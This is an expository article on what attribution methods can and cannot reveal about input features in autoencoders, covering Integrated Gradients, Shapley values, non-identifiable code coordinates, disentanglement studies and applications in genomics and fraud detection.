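# Interpreting autoencoders: what can and cannot be recovered about the role of each input feature

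## What an autoencoder computes, and four questions about an input feature

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. It needs no labels because the input is also the target. Engineers use autoencoders to compress large datasets, clean up noisy signals, flag unusual records and, more recently, study the inside of language models. In most of these uses, people eventually ask what one input feature (a gene, a pixel, a sensor reading) contributed to the result, a question that sometimes has a precise answer and often has several.

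The network has two parts. The encoder, written $f$, maps an input $x$ with $n$ features to a code $z$ with $k$ entries, the code coordinates. The decoder, written $g$, maps the code back to a vector of the same shape as the input:

$$z = f(x), \qquad \hat{x} = g(z) = g(f(x)).$$

Training adjusts the weights of both parts together. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis on the use of autoencoders for representation learning*, write the goal as minimising $\sum_x d(x, g(f(x)))$ over the training inputs, where $d$ is a distance, usually the squared error. For a single input the reconstruction error is then

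$$e(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2,$$

which some people divide by $n$.

A network with enough capacity could bring this error to zero by copying its input, but it would then be useless. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, points out that a good autoencoder has a low error on inputs like its training data and a high one on most others, whereas a network that only copies has zero error on every input. The main kinds of autoencoder differ in how they prevent this copying.

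An undercomplete autoencoder has fewer code coordinates than input features, so it has to discard something. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, it compresses the data onto the same flat subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) therefore treats the nonlinear network as a generalisation of PCA that can follow a curved surface. It also warns that a narrow code guarantees little by itself, because a powerful enough encoder could use a single code coordinate to number the training examples, and a powerful enough decoder could look each one up.

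A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original input from a copy with noise added or some features blanked out. A variational autoencoder (VAE) maps each input to a probability distribution over codes, usually a normal distribution, and its training loss includes a penalty for differences between that distribution and a fixed one called the prior. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have more code coordinates than input features, but a penalty such as $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ keeps most of the coordinates at or near zero for any one input.

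### Why the network counts as a black box

Every parameter and intermediate value in an autoencoder can be inspected. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a very small autoencoder for card and bank transactions, with ten input features and successive layers of 8, 4, 8 and 10 units. The network has 224 weights, plus the constant that each unit adds, and all of these numbers would fit on a sheet of paper.

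Every input feature reaches each of the autoencoder's four code coordinates through all eight units of the first layer. Each unit applies a ReLU, which passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Which units output zero depends on the transaction, so a coordinate's value can follow up to $2^8 = 256$ different linear formulas, each with its own coefficient for each input feature. Even when every weight is known, no single number describes the role of, for example, feature 3 in coordinate 2.

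Larger networks have the same problem. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the derivative of one unit with respect to an earlier one as a sum over all paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The weights are fixed after training, but the slopes change with the input, so a feature's influence does too.

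The other obstacle is that code coordinates have no predefined meaning. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts an encoder with an idealised predictor for prostate cancer that has two outputs, the risk of death with treatment and the risk without it. A doctor can ask which patient features raise either risk, or which ones drive the difference between them, which is the effect of treatment. An encoder's second coordinate has no such description, because training only required that the decoder could use it. Even a complete account of which inputs change the coordinate would therefore leave open what it represents. Attribution methods also need one chosen output to explain, and an encoder offers no obvious choice. In 2020, Charte and colleagues could cite only a few recent attempts to explain how an autoencoder forms its code.

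### The four questions

"What does this feature do?" is too loose a question for a network with a code in the middle. It splits into four:

1. Which inputs set one code coordinate, $z_j = f_j(x)$?
2. Which inputs set the code as a whole, the vector $f(x)$?
3. What does a code coordinate do to the output $g(z)$?
4. Which inputs caused a score or decision, such as a high reconstruction error $e(x)$ or a verdict that another program computes from the code?

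A toy example shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Two thermometers hang in the same room and give the same reading in every training record. An autoencoder with a single code coordinate might learn the encoder $z = x_1$ and the decoder $\hat{x} = (z, z)$, which reconstruct every training record perfectly. If the thermometers then read 20 and 23 degrees, the code is 20, the reconstruction is (20, 20) and the squared error is 9.

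The second thermometer has no influence on the code, but the code coordinate controls the output for both thermometers. The error is $(x_2 - x_1)^2$, which depends equally on both readings, since a small rise in $x_2$ changes it at the same rate as a small rise in $x_1$, in the opposite direction. The second thermometer therefore matters to the alarm even though it is irrelevant to the code. Because this code has only one coordinate, asking about that coordinate is the same as asking about the whole code. With thirty coordinates the answers can differ, because a feature can dominate one coordinate that barely varies and have little effect on the rest.

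### The attribution tools

An attribution gives each input feature $i$ a score $a_i$ that measures how much the feature contributed to one chosen number $h(x)$. This number can be a code coordinate, one entry of the output or the reconstruction error. Four formulas for $a_i$ recur in the literature.

The **gradient** is the plain derivative:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient measures how fast $h$ changes with a small change in feature $i$. For an encoder, the gradients of all code coordinates form the Jacobian matrix. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the gradient with a linear model of what two investments will be worth in ten years, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important.

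**Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the investor put 100 into the first investment and 5 into the second, the scores become 105 and 50, reversing the order. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient applies to the next unit of money and the product to the money already invested.

Both formulas use the slope at only one point, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $h(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$, the only input feature, gets no credit for moving the output from 0 to 1.

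Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, starts by choosing a second input $r$ for comparison. Its entries are the reference values: each $r_i$ stands in for feature $i$ when the method treats that feature as absent. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from $r$ to $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example with $r = 0$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change.

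That is no accident. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, the property that

$$\sum_i a_i = h(x) - h(r).$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus implies that the integrals, summed over all features, equal the total change in $h$ along the line. Gradient-times-input scores don't always sum to this change. For $h = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the scores are 1 and 1, which sum to 2, although the output is 1.

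Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features, which depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients to the same product at the same point using two references. With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second feature differs from the reference. Both attributions are correct for the reference used.

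Common references are all zeros, the average of the data, a sample of training inputs or, for images, a blurred copy. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input at which the prediction is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser, so that the scores divide up the prediction itself. An encoder has no such neutral input, because even a black image has a code like any other. The scores for a code coordinate therefore explain only the difference between the input's code and the reference's code.

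**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This formula gives the average change in the output from adding feature $i$, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

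Shapley values are also complete, yet they can disagree with Integrated Gradients even when the reference is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $h = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the point, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output of 1. The Shapley formula instead averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. The output stays at zero until both are present, so the feature added last is credited with the 1, and each feature averages one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

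In practice, the choice of method often depends on how much computation it needs. Exact Shapley values require the output for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, which is infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software estimates them from samples. Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

How much the choice of formula matters depends on how curved $h$ is. If $h$ is linear with weights $w_i$, then Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and the gradient times $(x_i - r_i)$ all reduce to $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which applies these methods to the features of sparse autoencoders, rightly treats their agreement on a linear model as a check on the code rather than a finding. The methods gave different scores on a small nonlinear network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles*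 (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a general version of this dependence on curvature. Suppose a method is complete for a fixed reference, gives zero to features without effect, and scores a sum of models by adding their scores. For smooth models, it must then equal the gradient times $(x_i - r_i)$ plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder.

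Deep networks are nonlinear enough that attribution methods can disagree substantially. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The trained function, the data and the process behind them

Even an undisputed attribution can support three different kinds of claim, which concern the trained function, the data, and the process that produced the data. In the thermometer example, the second thermometer has no effect on the code in one trained function. An encoder that read only the second thermometer, or the average of the two, would have reconstructed every training record just as well. The data show that the readings agree. They may agree because both instruments measure the same air, or because the second is a display wired to the first. The records would look the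 same either way, and they cannot be used to determine which instrument is wrong when the two differ.

Using the Shapley formula requires choosing between the first two kinds of claim, because $v(S)$ needs a rule for absent features. The interventional rule draws their values without regard to the features that are present. The conditional rule, also called observational, uses values that are likely given the present ones. Suppose the room averages 18 degrees and both thermometers read 20. To explain $z = x_1$, the interventional rule gives scores of 2 and 0, while the conditional rule gives 1 and 1 because either reading is enough to predict the code. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but several of their approximations assume independent features and so in effect use the interventional rule.

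Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right rule depends on the purpose, and tested this on two problems. In the first, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time in that order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. An applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know which features the bank's model uses.

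The second problem used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response. The researchers computed the response from 40 genes chosen at random out of 1,000, so that they would know the true causes. They fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread importance across correlated genes, including those that did not affect the response. That helps a biologist list candidate genes for the next experiment, but it does not identify which gene in a correlated group is the cause.

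*xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, similarly distinguishes between a feature's importance in one fixed predictive model, its importance for a learning algorithm across repeated training samples, and its importance in the data-generating process. The second level matters for autoencoders because a model from another training run might well rely on the other thermometer. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald and Bothmann, 2024) argues that importance scores reveal something about the data-generating process only under certain conditions, which differ from method to method.

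### Where the answer matters

All of this comes up when biologists compress gene activity. In *Deep Learning‐Based Multimodal Fusion of Whole‐Slide Images and RNA Sequencing*, Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez (2026) reduced the activity of about 48,000 genes in patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, to 30 code coordinates. They used these and 30 more coordinates from tissue images to sort the patients into groups of 150 and 8, with median survival of 454 and 138 days, respectively. To find the genes that most affected the code, they computed gradient times input for every gene and every coordinate, averaged the absolute values over patients, summed the averages over the 30 coordinates, and kept the 30 genes with the highest totals.

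That ranking describes only one trained encoder. Gradient times input also implicitly compares each value with zero, and the researchers had rescaled the expression values so that zero was the minimum. If they rescaled each gene separately, as is usual, the comparison is with a hypothetical patient who has the lowest observed expression of every gene, and probably no real patient fits that description. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez present the genes as hypotheses for further testing.

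The last of the four questions is the most pressing in fraud detection. Banks often lack labelled cases of fraud, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) lists autoencoders among the methods proposed for that situation. The ten-feature network in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* learned only from legitimate transactions, and its reconstruction error is an additional input to a separate fraud classifier. An explanation of that classifier may well rank the reconstruction error as the most important input. Because the error combines all ten features, an auditor would still have to find out which of them made it large.

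Researchers who study language models are instead interested in the code itself. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the". A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's internal activity represents that activity with a much larger set of coordinates, in the hope that each will match a single concept. Because the input features are also unnamed numbers, researchers have to work out what a coordinate stands for from the text that activates it and from how changing it affects the model's output.

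## Why the code's coordinates have no fixed meaning

We can show in one line of algebra that training a plain autoencoder does not give its code coordinates a meaning. Asking what a coordinate stands for wrongly assumes that it does.

Take a trained encoder $f$ and decoder $g$, and any invertible function $h$ that maps codes to codes. Let the new encoder be $h \circ f$, which computes the old code and then applies $h$. Let the new decoder be $g \circ h^{-1}$, which undoes $h$ before decoding. Then

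$$(g \circ h^{-1})\big((h \circ f)(x)\big) = g(f(x)).$$

The two networks produce the same reconstruction for every input, so they have the same reconstruction errors and the same plain training loss, which depends only on the reconstructions.

Suppose an encoder copies two features into the code, $z = (x_1, x_2)$. An equally good encoder outputs $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, and its decoder recovers the features as half the sum and half the difference of the two coordinates. The gradient of coordinate 1 with respect to feature 2 is 0 for the first encoder and 1 for the second.

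The chain rule gives the general effect on the Jacobian:

$$J_{h \circ f}(x) = J_h(f(x))\, J_f(x).$$

Each row of the new Jacobian, which holds the gradients of one coordinate, is a mixture of the old rows. If feature $i$ affects no coordinate, column $i$ of $J_f$ is zero and stays zero for every $h$. The choice of $h$ therefore affects which coordinate a feature influences and how strongly, but not whether the feature influences the code. Attributions for the reconstruction or its error don't change either, because $g \circ f$ stays the same.

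Adding up scores over all coordinates doesn't remove the problem. The glioblastoma study in the previous section ranked genes by their total score over 30 coordinates. If the encoder multiplied one coordinate by ten and the decoder divided it by ten, the reconstructions would be identical, but the genes that feed that coordinate would rank higher.

A real network can only use an $h$ that its layers can represent. If the encoder ends with a linear layer and the decoder begins with one, their weights can absorb any invertible linear $h$ exactly. A nonlinear $h$ needs more capacity. Two training runs with different random starting weights can therefore reach the same loss with quite different codes.

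### The linear case

When the layers are linear, we can work out exactly what training determines. Let $z = W_1 x$ and $\hat{x} = W_2 z$, where every feature of $x$ has mean zero. Training minimises the sum of $\|x - W_2 W_1 x\|^2$ over the data, which depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Eckart and Young's 1936 theorem gives the best product, as Kunin, Bloom and colleagues recount in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019). This product projects each input orthogonally onto the subspace that PCA finds, the span of the top $k$ principal directions. Bourlard and Kamp described the minima of this loss in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik extended the analysis in 1989 to every point where the gradient is zero.

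Let the columns of $U$ be those $k$ directions. The minima are then

$$W_1 = M U^\top, \qquad W_2 = U M^{-1},$$

for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$. Row $j$ of $W_1$ lists the weight of each input feature in coordinate $j$, and since $M$ is arbitrary, that row can be any nonzero vector in the subspace. If the top two directions out of three are feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone, coordinate 1 might be $x_1$, or $x_2$, or $5x_1 - 3x_2$. It will never include $x_3$.

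Plain training finds the subspace spanned by the principal components, but the code's coordinates don't correspond to the individual components. Those components are still a property of the data, and running PCA on the network's reconstructions recovers them.

Kunin and colleagues began with an apparent exception. Plaut had reported in 2018 that the principal directions do appear in the decoder of a trained linear autoencoder, as its left singular vectors. The symmetry should prevent this. They found the explanation in Plaut's code, which used L2 regularisation, a common penalty on the squares of the weights:

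$$\sum_x \|x - W_2 W_1 x\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2\right).$$

In a network with one feature and one coordinate, any weights with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ reconstruct the input perfectly, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The squared weights sum to 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the penalty favours weights of equal size. It also shrinks them a little. If the squared inputs sum to 4 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at $w_1 = w_2 = \pm 0.87$, and the network outputs 75% of each input.

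With more coordinates, stretching the code changes the sum of squared weights, whereas rotating or reflecting it does not. The penalty therefore cuts the symmetry from all invertible matrices down to rotations and reflections. Kunin and colleagues prove that the encoder is then the transpose of the decoder, and that at the minima

$$W_2 = U S R^\top,$$

where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation or reflection and $S$ is diagonal with entries $\sqrt{1 - \lambda/\sigma_i^2}$. Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared spread of the data along direction $i$. Directions with a spread below $\lambda$ drop out of the code entirely. Singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, recovers $U$ from $W_2$ as long as the spreads differ. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits with nine code coordinates, the decoder's singular vectors matched the principal directions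 under this penalty, but not without a penalty or with one on the product $W_2W_1$ alone.

The individual coordinates are still an arbitrary rotation of the components. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, studied two ways to align the coordinates with the components during training. One gives each coordinate a different penalty, so that the least penalized coordinate takes the direction with the most variance. The other, nested dropout, repeatedly switches off every coordinate after a randomly chosen position in the code, which pushes the most useful information into the early coordinates. Both have the ordered principal components as their optimum, and Bao and colleagues prove that with unequal penalties there are no other local minima.

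Gradient descent reaches that optimum very slowly. The loss surface resembles a circular trench with steep walls and an almost level floor. Moving across the trench rescales the code, and moving along the floor rotates it. The step size has to be small enough for the walls, so progress along the floor is a crawl. The usual measure of this mismatch is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For an averaged, non-random form of nested dropout it is at least

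$$\frac{8\,\sigma_1^2\,(k-1)^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_k^2},$$

even with the best possible dropout probabilities. That exceeds 8 for two coordinates and 2,888 for twenty.

In tests on synthetic data with 1,000 features, neither method met even a loose standard of alignment within 50,000 passes through the data when the code was large. The Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, helped with smaller codes but did not remove the limit. An update rule that explicitly rotates the code at each step did much better, so the slowness is avoidable. The reconstruction error falls quickly and then barely changes as the code rotates, so a flat loss curve is not evidence that the coordinates have settled.

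### The scale of the features

A linear code with a single coordinate cannot be rotated, so its weights are unique up to a common factor. But they still depend on the units of the input features.

Take two features with variances 4 and 1 and covariance 1:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variances along the two principal directions solve $v^2 - 5v + 3 = 0$, which gives 4.30 and 0.70. The direction with variance 4.30 is (0.96, 0.29), so the code is $0.96\,x_1 + 0.29\,x_2$, up to scale. Feature 1 has the larger weight in the code because it has most of the variance and squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally in both features.

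Now standardise, dividing each feature by its standard deviation (2 and 1). The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the top direction is (0.71, 0.71). The features now load equally. In the original units this code is $0.35\,x_1 + 0.71\,x_2$, so feature 2 has gone from less than a third of the weight of feature 1 to twice its weight.

The correlation between the features is 0.5 in both versions, and measuring feature 1 in a unit twice as large would have had the same effect as standardising. Neither answer is the right one, because raw units treat an error of one unit as equally bad for every feature, while standardising does the same for an error of one standard deviation. A claim that some gene or sensor dominates a code is incomplete unless it states how the features were scaled.

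### Asking for independent coordinates

Accurate reconstruction doesn't fix the code's axes, but one can also require its coordinates to be statistically independent. Much of the work on disentanglement assumes that a few independent factors generated the data, such as position, size and colour for pictures of simple objects. Researchers hope that a code with independent coordinates will have one coordinate for each factor.

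The best-known attempt is the beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It changes the variational autoencoder's loss by one number, $\beta$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is low when codes drawn from the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ give good reconstructions. The second is the VAE's penalty for differences between $q(z|x)$ and the prior $p(z)$, which is usually a set of independent standard normal variables. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. A larger $\beta$ limits how much information the code can carry and pushes its overall distribution towards independent coordinates.

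Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence alone does not identify the factors. Let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_d)$ be two or more independent factors with a joint density. Then infinitely many invertible functions $h$ give $h(s)$ exactly the same distribution as $s$, even though every entry of $h(s)$ depends on every entry of $s$ almost everywhere.

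They prove it by building $h$ in steps:

1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Pass each of these through the inverse of the normal distribution function. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply the vector by a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard normals is perfectly round, so its distribution does not change, but each new entry mixes all the old ones.
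4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on one entry at a time and have nonzero slopes, so they cannot undo the mixing in step 3.

Suppose the world produces data as $x = G(s)$. A world with factors $h(s)$ and generating function $G \circ h^{-1}$ would produce data with the same distribution. This is the symmetry from the start of the section, applied to the source of the data instead of the network. An algorithm given only $x$ can't distinguish the two worlds, yet a code that is disentangled in one is fully entangled in the other. A VAE's prior rules out any $h$ that changes the distribution of the codes, but infinitely many others remain.

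The theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, but Locatello and colleagues note that real ones may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. To look for signs of this, they trained 12,600 models, using six methods (the beta-VAE and five relatives), six penalty strengths for each method, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. Every model had the same architecture and ten code coordinates. The images were generated from known factors, so the researchers could score each code against those factors.

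The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

Someone without labels would also need a way to recognise the lucky runs. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Choosing settings on a labelled dataset and reusing them on another helped little. When the researchers chose settings by a score on one dataset and reused them on the same dataset with a new seed, the new model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score was also different.

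The penalties largely worked as intended, making the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated. But people normally use the mean of that distribution as the code, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated as the penalty grew. A saliency map for one coordinate of a beta-VAE therefore describes a single training run, unless separate evidence shows that other runs give similar results.

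*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, added a dataset of robot-arm photographs, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models, and reached the same conclusions. It also compared two models that look about equally disentangled when one varies each coordinate and watches the picture change. They scored 0.66 and 0.33 on the mutual information gap but 0.77 and 0.94 on DCI disentanglement, which reverses their order.

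### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026), which Locatello also co-authored, reports a more hopeful result. It separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. A representation has statistical identifiability if every optimal training run produces the same codes, up to some simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if those codes also match the factors that generated the data. A method can have statistical identifiability without structural identifiability.

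Their theorem on agreement between runs needs no assumption about true factors. It requires that all optimal networks give the same outputs, and that the decoder roughly preserves distances between nearby codes, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most $1 + L$. The codes from any two optimal runs then match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = C\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

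where $C$ does not depend on the network.

When $L = 0$, the decoders preserve distances exactly. If two such decoders produce the same outputs, their codes are undistorted maps of the same surface, so they can differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection. This guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases. The bound is $0.14\,C$ at $L = 0.01$ and $0.46\,C$ at $L = 0.1$.

A rotation still mixes the coordinates, so Nelson and colleagues remove it with independent component analysis (ICA). They first rescale the code so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then use ICA to search for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. This works only if the coordinates are not normally distributed, because independent normal variables of equal variance stay independent under any rotation. The order and signs of the coordinates remain undetermined,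 and there is a small error that grows with $\varepsilon$.

To recover the true factors from there, they assume that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, that the process generating the data also roughly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. If the factors are uniform, for example, the $h$ in that proof distorts distances, so the distance condition excludes it. If they are normal, $h$ can be a pure rotation, which preserves distances, so the normal case has to be excluded by assumption. Other assumptions can serve a similar purpose, such as a decoder in which each output depends on only a few coordinates.

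The distance condition holds in simple cases, such as Nelson and colleagues' example of a white square sliding across a black image. A small shift changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal movements produce equal changes in the image. If the square can also grow, a shift changes more pixels when the square is large, and distances are preserved only within limits. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check for real data. The theorems also assume unlimited data and perfect training.

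The experiments test the consequences instead. In pairs of autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, codes matched more closely when the decoders distorted distances less. In a pair of large masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the average mismatch was 0.197 of the code's diameter when the researchers could only reorder coordinates and flip signs. The best rotation, fitted by comparing the two models directly, reduced it to 0.109. ICA, which processes each model separately, reduced it to 0.145, which is 59% of the reduction from the best rotation.

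The disentanglement experiment applied ICA to the code of a plain autoencoder and compared the result with specialised methods on four datasets. The table gives modularity, which is 1 when each coordinate carries information about only one factor.

| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
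| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The gains over a plain autoencoder are large on the three sets of rendered images but nearly vanish on MPI3D, the only set of real photographs, where both specialised methods did slightly better than ICA. ICA also trailed the beta-VAE on average in compactness, the degree to which each factor sits in a single coordinate (0.40 against 0.55). The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, as earlier work on this benchmark had done, so the figures show the best that the method can do and leave open how to pick a good model without labels.

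Their last experiment, which was more realistic, tested whether a classifier could detect that a particular gene had been disrupted, using the code from a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They tested the classifier on laboratory plates it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original code, 0.690 after rescaling, 0.679 after rescaling and a random rotation, and 0.705 after ICA. ICA scored highest for all six genes. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so the direction of the axes affects its results. The improvements are modest, but the comparison with a random rotation is good evidence that ICA found better axes than chance would.

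### High scores for bad codes

All claims of recovered factors rest on some score that compares codes with the true factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested these scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They built artificial encoders with known properties instead of training any, so that any error had to come from the score.

The most popular metric in Joshi and colleagues' survey of 62 papers was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each factor with one coordinate to maximise the correlations, then averages them. When the true factors are correlated with one another, a coordinate that mixes several of them correlates well with each. MCC rose as high as 0.97 for such an entangled code, and Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 as the correlation between factors approaches 1. MCC can also be high when the code has lost information. An encoder that kept only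 one factor out of ten scored a perfect 1.0, because MCC averages only the pairs it can form.

Codes made of pure noise can score well too, because with many coordinates and few samples, some coordinates will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random codes with half as many coordinates as samples. This seems inconsistent with their own approximate formula for the effect, $\sqrt{2\ln k / N}$ for $k$ coordinates and $N$ samples, which gives only about 0.21 for 100 coordinates and 200 samples. Chance matches therefore inflate the score by an uncertain amount. As a remedy, they propose computing the same score for a random code and reporting it alongside, which takes little computation.

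DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate of the code matters for only one factor, according to a model trained to predict the factors from the code. For a linearly entangled code, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, although the code was no less mixed. The $R^2$ of a linear prediction was the most robust to noise and correlated factors. But it is the same for a code and any rotation of that code, so it can't show whether the individual coordinates mean anything.

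These failures bear only partly on the ICA results, because standard disentanglement benchmarks draw their factors independently, which removes the problem of correlated factors. Nelson and colleagues also used a newer family of scores, InfoMEC, which Joshi and colleagues do not rate in their summary table. Outside benchmarks, it may be unclear which factors a code should recover. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. An engineer can measure all four quantities, but only two can vary freely. A code that tracks only temperature and current contains the same information as one that tracks all four, and the choice between them depends on what the engineer wants to know.

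## From inputs to the code: attributing the encoder

The most direct way to explain an encoder is to treat each code coordinate $z_k$ as an output and compute gradient times input or Integrated Gradients for every input feature and every record in the data. In the glioblastoma study from the first section, with about 48,000 genes, 30 coordinates and 158 patients, this would give more than 200 million scores. These are too many to read individually, so researchers average them.

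### Averages over the data

The gene ranking by Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez adds up such averages. For gene $i$ and coordinate $k$, the average over their $N$ patients is

$$A_{ik} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left|\,x_i\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The genes whose biology the paper discusses at length came from a separate filter, which compared expression levels within each patient group and used no attributions.

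Kong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mining influential genes based on deep learning*, had used a similar method on far more data. They wanted a small set of "landmark" genes that a laboratory could measure cheaply and use to infer the rest. Their autoencoder, trained on about 100,000 expression profiles, compressed 22,268 measurements to 100 coordinates. They scored the inputs with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input and passes the difference back through the network. They kept the 943 genes with the highest average scores, to match the size of an existing landmark set that other researchers chose by clustering.

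Only 129 genes appeared in both sets. A separate neural network predicted the remaining genes better from the new set than from the old one. The worst-predicted gene had a correlation of 0.48 with its true values using the new set, and 0.0006 using the old set. This is good evidence that the ranking finds useful genes, but weaker evidence about the encoder, because gene activity is so correlated that many different sets of 943 genes might predict the rest well.

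This approach does not require gradients. Panizza and Cerione (2024), in *An interpretable deep learning framework identifies proteomic drivers of Alzheimer's disease*, compressed 1,080 protein measurements from 559 people's brains into seven coordinates. They shuffled one protein's values across the brains, ran the encoder again, and measured how much information each coordinate's new values carried about its old ones. They did this 20 times per protein. They counted a protein as important for a coordinate if both shuffling it disrupted the coordinate and its own level was informative about the coordinate.

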